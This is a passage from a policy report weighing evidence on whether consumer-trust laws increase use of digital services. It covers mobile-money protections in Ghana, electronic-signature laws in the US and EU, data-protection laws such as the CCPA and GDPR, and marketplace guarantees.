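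| Legal feature | All adults (percentage points) | Adults without a bank account (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy switching and shared payment platforms | +9.8* | +5.8* |
| All three consumer protections | +5.1 | +2.8 |
| Lighter identity checks for small or low-risk accounts | +3.8* | +1.7 |
| Non-banks may issue electronic money | +2.7* | +2.2* |
| Banks may use agents | +2.0 | +0.8 |
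| Legal force for electronic signatures | −0.5 | −1.0 |

The link between consumer protection rules and use narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level for all adults, and was well short of it for those without a bank account. Rules that opened the market to competitors had a clearer link with use. This fits the reasons people in the survey gave for not having a bank account, since 25% mentioned cost and 20% distance, which a liability cap doesn't reduce.

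The estimates are fragile because the model adjusts for many national characteristics with only 35 legal systems to compare. Gutierrez and Singh also say that their results don't establish causality, because countries may write laws after mobile banking takes off.

Gutierrez and Singh tried to reduce this problem by comparing rich and poor people within the same country. Where consumer protection was stronger, the poorest fifth lagged behind everyone else by an additional 3.7 percentage points in receiving money and 1.9 points in paying bills. They suggest that protection might raise the cost of the service, but call the result puzzling. Comparing people within countries removes anything that affects everyone's use equally, but countries with stronger consumer law may have wider gaps between rich and poor for some other reason, such as banks that mostly serve the better-off.

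According to a World Bank blog post on this research, mobile money grew in Uganda without strong consumer protection, but continuing problems with agents might hold back the network.

### An experiment on overcharging in Ghana

Annan (2023), in *Misconduct and Reputation under Imperfect Information*, tested ways to stop mobile-money agents in Ghana from cheating customers. Mobile-money providers there set the fees, and agents may not change them. Annan sent trained local residents to make real transactions in 130 villages and other small localities. Agents overcharged on 22% of transactions, and the excess averaged 82% of the official fee. Customers found this hard to detect. When asked for the correct fee on two sample transactions, they typically got it right 42% of the time, compared with 80% for agents. They also overestimated the problem, with 59% believing that agents had overcharged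 them, and about 62% said they distrusted agents.

Annan randomly assigned the localities to four groups. Customers in 31 localities learned the official fees, customers in 32 got a free phone number for reporting overcharging, customers in 35 got both, and customers in the remaining 32 got neither. The researchers visited three times over two months and gave agents the same information, so agents knew that their customers could check the fee or complain.

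Overcharging fell by 21 percentage points, or 72%, compared with the localities that got neither. The average cost of a transaction, including illegal charges, fell from about 1.7% of its value to 1.1%. In a survey about five months later, customers were moving about 46% more money each week. The share who used the service rose by 7.3 percentage points, and the share who saved money on their phones rose by 7.5. Agents' mobile-money revenue rose by about 55%, even though they overcharged less. Other agents in the same localities also overcharged less, although the researchers had not given them the information.

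Random assignment makes this experiment much better evidence than the national growth figures. The experiment helped customers enforce an existing rule that most of them lacked the information to apply, but it didn't test a liability cap or a refund.

Lower prices caused part of the effect, and possibly most of it. Annan calculates that customers responded about as strongly as people do when taxes or subsidies change the price of mobile money, so there is little need for a separate effect of trust to explain the response. But use rose mostly in localities where customers' beliefs about overcharging had changed significantly. Prices fell and trust rose together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

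The results are also better evidence about use than about adoption. Most customers distrusted agents, yet about 95% of the households in Annan's initial census already used mobile money. But overcharging had led these people to use the service less.

Competition can have a similar effect without any information campaign. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Increasing Mobile Money Competition Improves Services* describes another trial in rural Ghana, in which researchers added one or three new agents to some localities and misconduct fell by half.

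### Who was harmed and who stayed away

Payment systems can grow fast even when users suffer serious harm. In 2025, Brazil's Pix handled billions of payments a month, but its refund mechanism recovered less than 10% of the money that victims disputed. Growth figures don't show how many victims stopped using the system, because new users could easily outnumber them.

As with Britain's Faster Payments, the national totals count payments rather than people. Indians made 241.6 billion UPI payments in the year to March 2026, or about 170 per person, but a few hundred million frequent users could account for all of them. Annan's census covered only households within about five houses of an agent, so it can't show how many people further away had no account, or why.

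A trust rule can keep people out. The 2017 Indian circular let banks refuse electronic services, other than cash withdrawals, to customers who didn't give a mobile number. Banks needed the number to send fraud alerts, but the condition shut out people without a phone.

The first people to join a fast-growing payment system are usually those with the most to gain, such as workers sending wages to distant families. They adopt without any rule, as in the first section's worked example. Others may trust a private guarantee, such as Alipay's escrow service in China. If a legal guarantee did bring in some of the remaining people a few years earlier, their payments would barely show up in totals like India's.

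## Did electronic-signature laws speed up e-commerce?

Electronic-signature laws address the risk that a court won't enforce a contract because the parties signed it online, which is a different obstacle from fear of fraud. These laws settled a real legal doubt in the United States and Europe, and they probably helped businesses such as lending and stockbroking, where customers have to sign something. There is no good evidence that they increased online shopping, which rarely needed a signature. Utah, Washington State and the EU also tried to promote one signing technology, but for years hardly anyone used it.

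### The doubt about online contracts

Many American statutes require a signed document before a court will enforce an agreement. The best known is the Statute of Frauds, which covers sales of land and larger sales of goods, among other contracts. Wittie and Winn (2000), in *Electronic Records and Signatures under the Federal E-Sign Legislation and the UETA*, trace doubts about whether electronic messages met this requirement to the early 1980s, when companies began sending each other orders by computer. Regular trading partners could sign one paper agreement to cover all their later messages, although it was unclear whether even that satisfied the statute. Strangers who met online would have found it too expensive to sign paper first.

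The legal doubt about electronic signatures came from particular statutes that a judge might read as requiring ink. Towle explains in *E-Signatures* that American commercial law had for fifty years counted any symbol as a signature if the person adopted it to authenticate a document. Initials, a thumbprint or a printed letterhead could all qualify. In 1996 New York's highest court held that the sender's name at the top of a fax did not count as a signature on a guarantee, because fax machines print that line on everything, whether or not the sender means to sign. By this test, a name typed at the end of an email could well have been a signature.

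Ordinary purchases faced even less risk of being unenforceable for lack of a signature. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, requires a signed document only for goods priced at $500 or more. It waives that requirement once the buyer has paid, as people do when they buy with a card, and the seller has accepted the money.

### Laws that chose the technology

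Utah passed the first American law for online contracts between strangers. According to *Misplaced Priorities*, a law-review article on the Act, the governor signed it on 9 March 1995. It gave legal force to digital signatures, which in this context means a specific kind of cryptography:

1. The signer has two linked keys, which are long numbers, and keeps one private and publishes the other.
2. Software reduces the document to a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, then encrypts the code with the private key.
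3. The recipient decrypts the code with the public key and computes a new code from the document that arrived.
4. If the codes match, the holder of the private key signed exactly this text.

A match doesn't show who holds the private key. Utah therefore planned for certification authorities, firms that check a person's identity and vouch that a public key belongs to them. Supporters expected a lively market. One supporter, Danielson, told Government Technology magazine that national banks would supply keys for high-risk deals and the body shop on the corner would supply a "$250 key".

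The market for digital signatures under Utah's law never developed. In December 2005 the technologist Windley welcomed a plan to repeal the law because nobody was using it (*Erasing the Digital Signature Law*, 2005). Utah repealed it the next year. The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* gives two reasons: the technology had not caught on, and Utah's approach was out of step with the neutral laws of 2000. Washington State passed a similar law in 1998 and kept it until 2019. By then the state had no licensed certification authorities, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report HB 1908* (2019), and both chambers voted unanimously for repeal.

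The same cryptography succeeded elsewhere. Wittie and Winn note that online shops already used digital certificates to secure connections with customers' browsers. Those certificates identify a machine and require nothing of the customer. Under Utah's version, each person had to obtain a key, look after it and persuade others to accept it. Few American firms that issued certificates to the public checked applicants' identities rigorously, and few home computers were secure enough to protect a key, so a careful business had little reason to rely on one. If Ross Anderson is right that such laws move the risk of forgery onto the supposed signer, customers had little reason to want one either.

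The EU's 1999 directive combined the two approaches. It recognised all electronic signatures in general terms, including a typed name or a PIN, but guaranteed only "qualified" signatures the same status as handwritten ones. A qualified signature needed a certificate that met the directive's standards and a secure signing device, usually a smart card.

The European Commission's *Report on the operation of Directive 1999/93/EC* (2006) found that people had used qualified signatures much less than expected. Smart cards and readers were expensive, and firms that had to keep signed documents for 30 years or more didn't know how to keep them readable and verifiable. But the main reason was that service providers had little incentive to build a signature that worked everywhere. A bank gains nothing when its customers use its device to sign a contract with an insurer, and may be liable if something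 goes wrong. Banks therefore issued their own one-time passwords, and online banking was taking off in most of the EU without qualified signatures.

The European Commission's *Electronic signatures* (2006), a press release on the directive's review, says the slow take-up of electronic signatures was holding back online trade. But the review contains no estimate of lost trade, and its best example, online banking, grew with the simplest kind of signature. The review's more modest conclusion is that the directive had brought legal certainty, and that legislation can't create demand for the technology.

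### Laws that accept any signature

American law instead accepted any technology. In July 1999, a national body of state-appointed lawyers approved the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law for states to adopt. Congress based much of E-SIGN on it the following year. Under both, an electronic signature is any sound, symbol or process that a person attaches to a record with the intent to sign it, so clicking "I agree" can be enough. UETA also covers programs that act "without review or action by an individual" (the wording in Utah's version), a provision that now matters for AI assistants.

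Neither law requires proof of who clicked, which makes signing easy but leaves the parties to settle questions of proof themselves. John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, complained in 2002 that E-SIGN had wiped out an emerging consensus on digital signatures. Without a standard, companies hesitated to accept electronic signatures until a court had tested them, but their hesitation meant that few cases could reach a court (Wolverton 2002, *Despite law, few people use e-signatures*, CNET). Utah's experience suggests that the consensus wouldn't have brought many users anyway.

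E-SIGN also requires firms to get consumers' consent before electronically sending information that a statute entitles them to receive in writing, but this safeguard doesn't address forgery. Wolverton quotes consumer lawyer Margot Saunders, who warned that a thief with someone's electronic signature could sell their house. A cardholder whose number was stolen owed at most $50, but the victim of a forged electronic signature had no such cap. E-SIGN mostly gave certainty to firms, so it only weakly fits the definition of a consumer trust rule in this report's first section.

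### Why the American dates are a poor test

States adopted UETA at different times, so a researcher could try to measure its effect on online sales by difference-in-differences. No published study appears to have done this, and it would be hard to do.

First, states had little time to differ. UETA was ready only in July 1999, and E-SIGN applied the same basic rule to the whole country from 1 October 2000, so no state could have had a head start of more than about 14 months. Eighteen states had passed UETA by June 2000, according to Wittie and Winn, and 22 by November, according to *Electronic Contracting in Delaware*, a guide by the law firm Potter Anderson.

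The effect would also have been small compared with the growth already under way. *Rule of law and the international diffusion of e-commerce* (Shih, Dedrick and Kraemer, 2005) cites market estimates of $162 billion for American e-commerce in 2000 and $991 billion in 2004, which is growth of about 57% a year. If UETA had raised a state's growth rate to 68%, a six-month lead would have put it less than 4% ahead of a state growing at 57% when E-SIGN took effect. Ordinary differences between states such as California and Mississippi could easily hide or produce a gap of that size.

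It is also hard to compare states that had passed UETA with states that hadn't. By August 2000 only Massachusetts and Michigan had no law on electronic signatures, so most states without UETA had a different one. California was the first state to pass UETA, but consumer groups there won so many exemptions that it became harder for businesses to use electronic documents with consumers. And an online shop in one state sells to customers in all the others, so it isn't obvious which state's sales a law should affect.

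States that adopted UETA after 2000 gained some additional rules, such as those for determining who sent a message and when it arrived. A study of these later adoptions would measure the effect of those rules, but not that of the basic right to sign online.

Zemnick (2001), in *The E-Sign Act*, argued that conflicting state laws, including UETA, were hindering e-commerce and that E-SIGN would fix this. American e-commerce grew about sixfold in the four years after 2000, but it grew about eightfold in the rest of the world, where E-SIGN didn't apply. Fast American growth after the law is therefore not evidence that the law worked. The comparison doesn't show that E-SIGN failed either, because other countries were catching up from a lower base and many were passing signature laws of their own.

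### What people signed online after 2000

The better evidence comes from comparing kinds of transaction. If E-SIGN removed an obstacle, its effects should appear only where firms had needed signatures.

The reports from 2002 roughly fit this pattern. Wolverton found that people were buying books and video games online without signing anything, as they had before the law. Multichannel Merchant's *Sign on the Cyber Line* reported that few online merchants used e-signature technology nearly two years after E-SIGN. Stockbrokers were ahead. Financial Planning's *Security, Apathy Still Hamper Digital Signatures* reported that customers of E-Trade, Charles Schwab and Harrisdirect could open an account online and begin trading. In the summer of 2001, Wells Fargo began taking applications for government-backed student loans entirely online, with a PIN from the Department of Education as the signature.

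Mortgages and car sales, the transactions that E-SIGN's supporters had talked about most, still mostly required ink signatures in 2002. A lawyer told Wolverton that even people comfortable with the internet liked to have a stack of paper and someone in the room for a big deal. Texas Instruments let suppliers place orders through an encrypted network, but only after they had signed a paper contract. These reports show which businesses moved first, but without counts of signed contracts, they can't show how fast e-signing spread or how much of it would have happened without the law.

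American tax returns are a useful case because the signature was a separate step that the tax authority could remove. The Internal Revenue Service accepted electronic returns from 1997 but also made most people post a signed form. In 2001 it began to let them sign with a PIN. In spring 2002 about two-thirds of taxpayers were still posting paper returns. Removing the signature step hadn't fixed other problems with electronic filing. The IRS was rejecting about 10% of electronic returns because details such as birth dates didn't match its records, and it didn't accept every form electronically.

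Lawyers in this field give the laws more credit. DLA Piper's *eSignature and ePayment News and Trends* (2025) calls E-SIGN "a gating issue" for businesses that wanted to use the internet, and Troutman Pepper (2021) argues that the neutral laws made it possible to use remote contracts widely and with confidence. They may well be right about loans and leases, since a bank won't lend on a document that a court might refuse to enforce. But a law that took effect in 2000 can't explain why so many firms and customers took years to start doing business online. The law was probably necessary for some kinds of online business, but it wasn't enough on its own for any of them.

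### Europe's second attempt

In 2014 the EU adopted a regulation known as eIDAS to replace its directive. The regulation kept the qualified signature, added services such as electronic seals and time stamps, and let people use a national electronic identity to access public services in other member states. Its rules apply directly in every EU country, so governments no longer had to write their own versions.

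The European Commission's *Report on the evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2021) found that eIDAS had established legal certainty and that the use of signatures and related services had grown, though unevenly between countries. The evaluation has no comparison group, and the pandemic pushed people online during the same period, so it can't show how much of the growth came from the regulation. The cross-border identity scheme did worse. It included national identities covering only 59% of the EU's population, and few public services accepted them. Its quantifiable costs had so far exceeded its benefits. The scheme mainly served people living outside the member state they were born in, about 3% of the population, which may partly explain its low use.

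Recent figures from Spain suggest that demand for strong signatures comes largely from dealings with the state. The Spanish statistics office, INE, reports that 84% of firms with ten or more employees use electronic signatures. Of those firms, 99% use them with public authorities, and only 29%, or about a quarter of all firms surveyed, use them with customers or suppliers. Spanish companies generally have to deal with the state online, so their high use of electronic signatures reflects an obligation more than trust.

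In Austria, people made 69.2 million qualified signatures through one provider, A-Trust, in 2025, according to its *EcoStats 2025* (2026). That is about seven or eight per resident. The total includes e-government, and A-Trust has an interest in reporting a large number, but it is far more than in 2006, when people hardly used qualified signatures. Their legal status had not changed since the 1999 directive, but Austrians had gained a common digital identity, ID Austria, and public services to use it on. Windley had suggested something similar for Utah in 2005, a digital signature with every driving licence.

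### Courts, contracts and e-commerce across countries

Signature laws are one small part of a legal system. Shih and colleagues tested whether the whole system matters for e-commerce, using data on 30 countries from 1998 to 2001. They compared e-commerce per person, including sales between businesses, with a 0-to-10 rule-of-law score, which rates how well a country enforces its laws. They pooled all the years into one regression and adjusted for income, internet use, secure servers, region and several other factors.

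Countries with a higher rule-of-law score had more e-commerce. The coefficient was 0.159, or 0.109 in a second model that let the rule of law change the effect of other factors, and both were statistically significant. In the second model, credit card ownership was more strongly linked to e-commerce where the rule of law was strong (one standard deviation above average), with a slope of 0.050, compared with 0.002 where it was weak. Shih and colleagues suggest that people with cards don't use them online if they have no recourse against a dishonest seller.

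They measured their explanatory factors a year before the e-commerce they were explaining, to rule out reverse causation. The lag makes no difference for the rule of law, because each country has one fixed score. But that score comes from a study published in 1997, so e-commerce from 1998 to 2001 can't have raised it. Reverse causation is a bigger worry for secure servers, which firms buy to sell online. It would be a serious problem for any similar study of signature laws, since governments tend to write such laws once online trade is growing.

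The rule-of-law result has other weaknesses. Each country's score is fixed, so the study really compares only 30 countries. Countries with good courts also tend to have good banks and postal services, so their effects are hard to separate. Twelve of the 30 countries have the maximum score of 10, yet e-commerce per person among them ranged from $131 in Belgium to $591 in the United States. The data also look rough, since Argentina and Mexico have the same e-commerce figure to the cent, and Greece and Portugal also match each other.

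Shih and colleagues support the regression with a 2002 survey of more than 2,100 business sites in ten countries. For the seven countries in both datasets, the table shows the share of firms that rated each problem a serious barrier to e-commerce.

| Country | E-commerce per person | Privacy or security worries | Inadequate legal protection for online purchases | Business laws that don't support e-commerce |
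|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $622 | 55% | 21% | 22% |
| United States | $591 | 47% | 12% | 8% |
| Denmark | $326 | 23% | 12% | 15% |
| Singapore | $283 | 48% | 44% | 35% |
| Germany | $223 | 25% | 21% | 5% |
| France | $124 | 20% | 39% | 24% |
| Mexico | $19 | 58% | 45% | 27% |

Worries about privacy and security were common in the two countries with the most e-commerce, much as American consumers ranked security first but kept paying by card. Complaints about legal protection are more closely related to the level of e-commerce, though Singapore is an exception. The last column comes closest to measuring the problem signature laws were meant to fix, and the United States has one of the lowest figures. E-SIGN may be part of the reason, but the survey took place only once, at least 16 months after the law took effect, so it can't show whether American firms had complained more before.

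## Did data-protection laws make people readier to use online services?

The American payment surveys suggested that worry about personal information, more than fear of losing money, kept some people from paying bills online. Data-protection laws address that worry, but the evidence on whether they make people readier to use online services is mixed. Californians turned to online lenders more than their neighbours did after a privacy law took effect in 2020, and users of a shopping app shared more receipts after newer laws in California and Virginia. Both estimates have serious weaknesses. In the EU, the average website lost visitors after the GDPR. Nearly everyone in these studies was already online, so the results are more relevant to use than to adoption.

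### Online lenders in California

The strongest evidence for a trust effect comes from mortgages. The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since January 2020, lets residents find out what personal information a firm holds about them, have it deleted and stop the firm from selling it, though firms may still collect it. In *Privacy regulation and fintech lending*, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues (2023) tested whether the act made Californians readier to borrow from online lenders, defined as those that can preapprove a mortgage applicant online. They expected online lenders to gain more than banks because people trusted online lenders less to begin with. In a 2020 survey, about 70% of American households had high trust in traditional financial institutions to keep their data safe, compared with about 30% for financial technology companies.

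The study uses 900,270 mortgage applications from 2018 to 2021 in counties on either side of California's borders with Arizona, Nevada and Oregon. The act protects only Californians, but California's housing market may also have changed in ways its neighbours' didn't. Doerr and colleagues therefore measured the gap between online lenders and banks on each side of the border and compared the two gaps. The table, calculated from their simplest model, shows how much applications to a typical lender in a neighbourhood grew after the act, relative to banks outside California.

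| | Banks | Online lenders | Online lenders' lead over banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring states | 0% (baseline) | +31% | 31% |
| California | +13% | +69% | 50% |

Online lenders were pulling ahead of banks everywhere, so only the difference between the two leads can be attributed to the act. Dividing 1.50 by 1.31 gives an additional gain of 14%. A stricter model, which compares lenders within the same neighbourhood and year, gives 14.6%.

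The June 2023 draft, *Privacy regulation and fintech lending* (2023), reported as its main result that online lenders' market share rose by up to 19% relative to its earlier level. They received 16.3% of applications in the average neighbourhood before the act, so a 19% rise would take them to about 19.4%. By August the estimate had fallen to 2.2 percentage points, or 13%.

The abstract of the version published in *Management Science*, also titled *Privacy Regulation and Fintech Lending*, gives no market-share figure and concentrates on how online lenders treated applicants. After the act, their interest rates fell relative to other lenders' rates, they turned down more applicants, they relied more on unconventional credit scores, and their default rates fell by more. They also granted more mortgages. The proposed explanation is that applicants shared more data, which helped online lenders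 tell safe borrowers from risky ones. This explanation concerns what people disclose once they apply, so it could be true even if few people had been avoiding online lenders before the act.

### The pandemic, house prices and a rival explanation

The act took effect less than three months before the first lockdowns. Bank branches closed, interest rates fell and homeowners rushed to refinance, all of which could have helped online lenders. The border comparison removes any boost that was the same on both sides, but not one that was larger in California. The data are yearly, so they don't separate the weeks before the pandemic from the rest of 2020. They also begin in 2018, so only the change from 2018 to 2019 can be used to check whether online lenders and banks were moving in parallel before the act.

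Doerr and colleagues re-estimated the effect in several ways to deal with these problems.

| Version of the estimate | Online lenders' additional gain in California |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 14.6% |
| Allowing for local Covid cases, deaths and travel | 14.0% |
| Home purchases only | 9.2% |
| Refinancing only | 11.4% |
| Compared only with other lenders that aren't banks | 11.1% |
| Allowing for local house-price growth | 5.9% |

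The effect barely changes in the pandemic test, and it appears for both home purchases and refinancing. But the estimates for the two groups are both below the main estimate. If refinancing grew more in California, and online lenders specialised in it, this would have raised the main estimate even if no one became more trusting. The samples also differ, which could explain part of the gap.

Controlling for house prices makes a bigger difference, cutting the estimate by 60%. It also shrinks the sample by about 40%, though, and the lost neighbourhoods may account for some of the drop. At the lower estimate of 5.9%, online lenders' share of applications would have risen by less than one percentage point.

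The act's wording raises another doubt, because it exempts personal information that a federal financial-privacy law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, already covers, according to the statutory text in the Vermont Legislature's *California Delete Act Exemptions* (2026). The federal law covers what people tell a lender to get a loan. Lenders must still follow the California act for other information, according to *exempt or not exempt* (2019), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. So the new rights to delete data and stop its sale mostly didn't apply to the contents of a mortgage application, though Californians could still sue after a data breach.

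The act may still have reassured people who had never heard of the exemption. Doerr and colleagues cite a survey of 1,500 Californian adults in which about 70% had seen the privacy notices the act requires on websites, and more than half had used one of their new rights. Awareness of the British refund rule was much lower in its first year.

Gupta, McGowan and Ongena (*The cost of privacy*, 2023) suggest that online lenders gained because the act hurt banks. They found that the act raised the average Californian bank's spending on lawyers, data processing and telecommunications by $880,000 a quarter. Mortgage rates in California rose by 0.048 percentage points, which adds $4,350 to the lifetime cost of an average loan. Lenders that aren't banks sell most of their loans and pass much of the compliance cost and legal risk to the buyers, while banks keep more of their loans. Bank mortgage lending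 in California fell by 3.4% relative to lending by these other lenders.

If that whole 3.4% showed up in the border comparison, it would account for less than a quarter of the main estimate but more than half of the 5.9%. This is a rough comparison because Gupta and colleagues measure the volume of lending, while Doerr and colleagues count applications. Doerr and colleagues reply that compliance costs can't explain why online lenders turned down more people and used more unconventional credit scores. Their comparison with other non-bank lenders also supports their case, because those lenders sell their loans too, and online lenders still gained 11.1% relative to them.

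The two studies also disagree about prices. Doerr and colleagues found that online lenders' rates fell by 0.079 percentage points relative to banks' rates. Gupta and colleagues found that banks and other lenders raised their rates by similar amounts, though an earlier draft of the paper showed an increase of 0.08 points at banks and none elsewhere. The results are sensitive to the choice of lenders and model, but the California act probably did not harm online lenders and may have brought them a few more customers.

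### What people shared after newer American laws

In January 2023 California strengthened its act and a similar law took effect in Virginia. *In Privacy We Trust* (Demirci, Israeli and Ascarza, 2025) studied a shopping app that rewards people for uploading their receipts and earns money by sharing the data with advertisers and brands. Under the new laws, the app had to explain more clearly what it collected and let people opt out of the sale of their data. The study followed 15,806 people who joined in the first week of October 2022. It compared users in the two states with users elsewhere, giving more weight to those whose uploads had followed a similar path before January.

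Uploads in California and Virginia rose by 9.2% relative to the comparison group, or about 0.38 receipts per person a week. A second method gave 5.4%. The app hadn't changed its rewards, and a federal survey of household spending showed no matching rise in what people bought. Demirci and colleagues calculate that the app could have achieved the same increase by adding only two points, worth a fifth of a cent, to its average reward.

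The main estimate, a rise of 9.2% or 0.38 receipts a week, also looks doubtful next to the separate results for less and more active users. Uploads rose by about 7% (0.06 receipts a week) among the less active half and by 0.6% (0.04 receipts) among the more active half. The effect for everyone should lie between the two, but the main estimate is larger than both, and the halves together imply a rise of only about 0.05 receipts a week. The reason may be that Demirci and colleagues built a separate comparison group for each half. If so, the size of the effect depends heavily on the choice of comparison group.

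One result in the study comes close to measuring adoption. The share of users who had linked an email or shopping account to the app, which meant handing over a password, rose by 0.35 percentage points from about 3%.

The federal spending survey gives some independent support, because state privacy laws don't apply to it and it pays no rewards per answer. After January 2023, people in the two states answered 1.45 percentage points more of the spending questions, from a base of about 96%. They were also 5 points less likely to raise privacy concerns with the interviewer, from a base of about 14%. The laws may have reassured people even about organisations they didn't cover. But when Demirci and colleagues ran the same test on the California act of 2020, they found no significant change in either measure. That weakens the trust explanation for the mortgage results, which depends on the 2020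 act having made Californians less worried about their data.

### A rule that cut off the data

Unlike the American laws, which left firms free to collect personal information, a rule that Google imposed on Android phones in January 2019 stopped lending apps from reading borrowers' call records. It wasn't a law, but it worked like a strict one. Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *When Privacy Protects but Excludes*, studied its effect on a large Indian online lender. The lender had used the records to map borrowers' social circles, so that its collectors could contact friends, relatives or colleagues when someone fell behind on repayments. iPhone users borrowed from the same lender on the same terms and weren't affected, so they make a natural comparison group.

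Applications from Android users rose by about 26%, a much larger response than in the American studies. But the lender became stricter, and its approval rate fell by 16 to 18 percentage points, or about a quarter. The two changes nearly cancel out, leaving slightly fewer borrowers. For example, if the lender approved 68 of every 100 applications before the rule, it would receive 126 afterwards and approve about 51% of them, or 64.

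Chances fell most for the young, the poor, first-time borrowers and members of disadvantaged castes. Established borrowers were largely unaffected. Many of the excluded applicants didn't find credit elsewhere. A loan from this lender raised a person's chance of later borrowing from any formal lender by 13.7 percentage points, so a refusal could also make later loans less likely.

Agarwal and colleagues interpret the rise in applications as a measure of how much people value privacy. They estimate this value at 14.3% of a month's income, enough to leave borrowers as a group 0.53% better off while the lender's profits fell by 15%. But the rule also removed the threat of a debt collector phoning a borrower's family, which some new applicants may have cared about much more than privacy in general. Rejected applicants who reapplied would also have added to the count, so the number of new customers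 may have risen by less than 26%.

### What Europeans did after the GDPR

The GDPR goes further than the American laws because firms generally need a legal basis, most often the person's consent, before they use any personal data. People may be more willing to consent than companies feared. Godinho de Matos and Adjerid (2022), in *Consumer Consent and Firm Targeting After GDPR*, found that more customers of a large telecoms provider agreed to each of several uses of their data when the provider experimentally asked for consent in the way the law requires. The share who didn't consent fell from 43% to 28%, according to *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* (2023), which summarises the experiment. Customers still mostly refused uses that were sensitive or had little to do with the service.

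The company's sales also rose, and more customers became tied to contracts. Customers gave the company permission to use more of their data when it asked clearly, and Godinho de Matos and Adjerid attribute the gains to the targeted offers it could then send to households that were open to them. The experiment covered only people who already had a phone or internet contract, so it doesn't show whether the law drew in anyone new.

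The web data are less encouraging. Goldberg and colleagues found a 12% fall in recorded page views, but estimated that the real fall was between zero and 8.1%. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* covers many more websites (6,387 in 13 countries) and a longer period. The researchers compared each website's traffic with that of five similar sites that were in the same industry but not covered by the law.

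| | 3 months after the law | 18 months after |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to the average website | −4.9% | −10.0% |
| Number of different visitors | −0.8% | −6.6% |
| Visits per visitor | −1.6% | −0.6% |

(The rows don't multiply exactly, because they are averages and the visitor counts cover fewer websites.)

By 18 months, most of the loss came from people who no longer visited a website, while those who still came were about as active as before. This doesn't mean that 6.6% of Europeans left the internet. If everyone reads nine websites instead of ten, the average website loses a tenth of its visitors, but nobody has gone offline. About 24% of the websites gained visits, which also suggests that people moved between sites. Lefrere and co-authors, whose study of news websites the researchers discuss, found no change in total traffic.

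The best evidence that the law caused the decline comes from a comparison of EU and non-EU visitors to the same 1,104 websites, all based outside the EU. At the quarter of sites that depended least on EU visitors, EU traffic hardly changed relative to other traffic in the first three months. At the quarter that depended on them most, it fell by 19.2% relative to other traffic. To explain this pattern, a cause unrelated to the law would have had to drive away only EU visitors, and mostly from the sites that relied on them.

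### What firms did, and what users did

Cookie banners seem to explain little of the fall in web traffic after enforcement began. The share of websites showing one rose from 39% to 62% at that time. If banners had driven people away, traffic should have dropped most at the start and recovered as visitors got used to them, but it kept falling for another year. More people should also have left after seeing the first page, but the share who did so barely changed. Websites lost only about 1% to 2% of their traffic around the time they added a banner.

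Two explanations remain. Firms may have found it harder to reach new visitors because the law restricted the data they used to target advertising, or users may have become warier as regulators and newspapers drew attention to what websites collect. The decline was deepest seven to nine months after enforcement began, around the time the French regulator fined Google €50 million, which fits the second explanation. Sites that people visit for pleasure lost 15.2% of their visits over 18 months, compared with 8.1% for practical sites, so people seem to have dropped what they could most easily do without. But both explanations predict fewer visitors, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart without data on where visitors came from.

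Firms also changed in ways that traffic figures don't measure. Gupta and colleagues cite research showing that websites cut their connections to outside technology companies after the GDPR, particularly those involving personal data. Doerr and colleagues cite a study finding that the law reduced venture investment in firms that depend on data. Less investment in start-ups leaves people with fewer new services to adopt later, and studies of visits to existing websites don't count services that were never launched.

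### Sensitive data and health records

The laws seem to have done least to make people willing to share their most sensitive information. Receipts from health-related shops rose by only 1.7% in California and Virginia, compared with 6.5% for department stores. The telecoms customers also kept refusing the more sensitive uses of their data. On the European web, however, sites in industries that handle sensitive data lost 7.3% of their visits over 18 months, while other sites lost 12.4%. The law may have reassured people where they had most to worry about, or people may simply have needed those sites more.

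Medical records are a special case because the hospital, not the patient, decides whether to buy an electronic system. Patients decide at most whether the hospital may share their records. American states have set different rules on that sharing. A consent rule can make patients more willing to take part, but the hospital has to pay for collecting and tracking their consent.

A consent rule could either slow or speed hospitals' adoption of electronic systems, depending on who pays to administer it. Suppose a system costs a hospital $55,000 a year and would be worth $100,000 a year if every patient let the hospital share their records. Without a consent rule, distrustful patients object and only 60% take part, so the hospital gains $5,000. With the rule, 75% take part, but handling consent costs $20,000 and the hospital only breaks even. If the state pays that $20,000, the hospital gains $20,000,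 four times as much as without the rule.

### Which features go with more use

The clearest difference is between laws that give people control over their data and rules that take the data away from firms. The American laws let lenders and the shopping app keep the information their businesses relied on, so any gain in trust could turn into more business. Google's rule produced a bigger rise in demand, but it also removed the lender's way of enforcing repayment, so the lender cut back. A ban on collection may therefore increase use only where the service doesn't depend on the data.

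Letting people use a service without sharing data can raise demand even if nobody becomes more trusting. Choe, Matsushima and Shekhar (2025) show this in a model of the GDPR's consent requirement. People who strongly dislike giving up data can refuse and still buy the service, so more people buy it. The firm raises its price and ends up with less data. In the European web data, websites with few advertisements lost more visits (10.6%) than websites with many (7.5%), although one would expect the effect in the model to suit firms that charge for their services better than firms that rely on advertising. The gap shrank once the researchers adjusted for size, industry and the share of EU visitors.

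High fixed compliance costs are associated with less use, particularly of small providers. After the GDPR, the smallest tenth of websites lost 21.5% of their visits, compared with 9.0% for the largest tenth. In California, Gupta and colleagues found that banks raised rates and cut lending more in lower-income areas, where loans are smaller and compliance costs are a larger share of each one. This works against the purpose of a trust rule, because small and unfamiliar firms, which have the most to gain from a law that reassures their customers, are the least able to pay for compliance.

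When a firm has to ask for consent may matter as much as what it asks for. The telecoms company asked customers who already knew it, and many agreed. Websites have to ask people who have just arrived, and they lost far more traffic from visitors leaving altogether than from remaining visitors coming less often. American laws mostly let people start using a service first and object later, which probably hinders adoption less, although the consent is weaker.

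## Can guarantees from marketplaces and card networks do the work of legal rules?

Companies often promise customers more protection than the law requires, and when the promise is good, a legal rule may add little. Such promises work best when the company is well known, depends on repeat business and can make whoever cheated cover the loss. On eBay, a money-back guarantee led to better sellers. On Eachnet, an early Chinese marketplace that paid the refunds itself, stronger protection was associated with worse ratings and slower growth. Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who were already customers, so it is more informative about how people use a service than about whether they adopt it.

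### Why card networks promise more than the law requires

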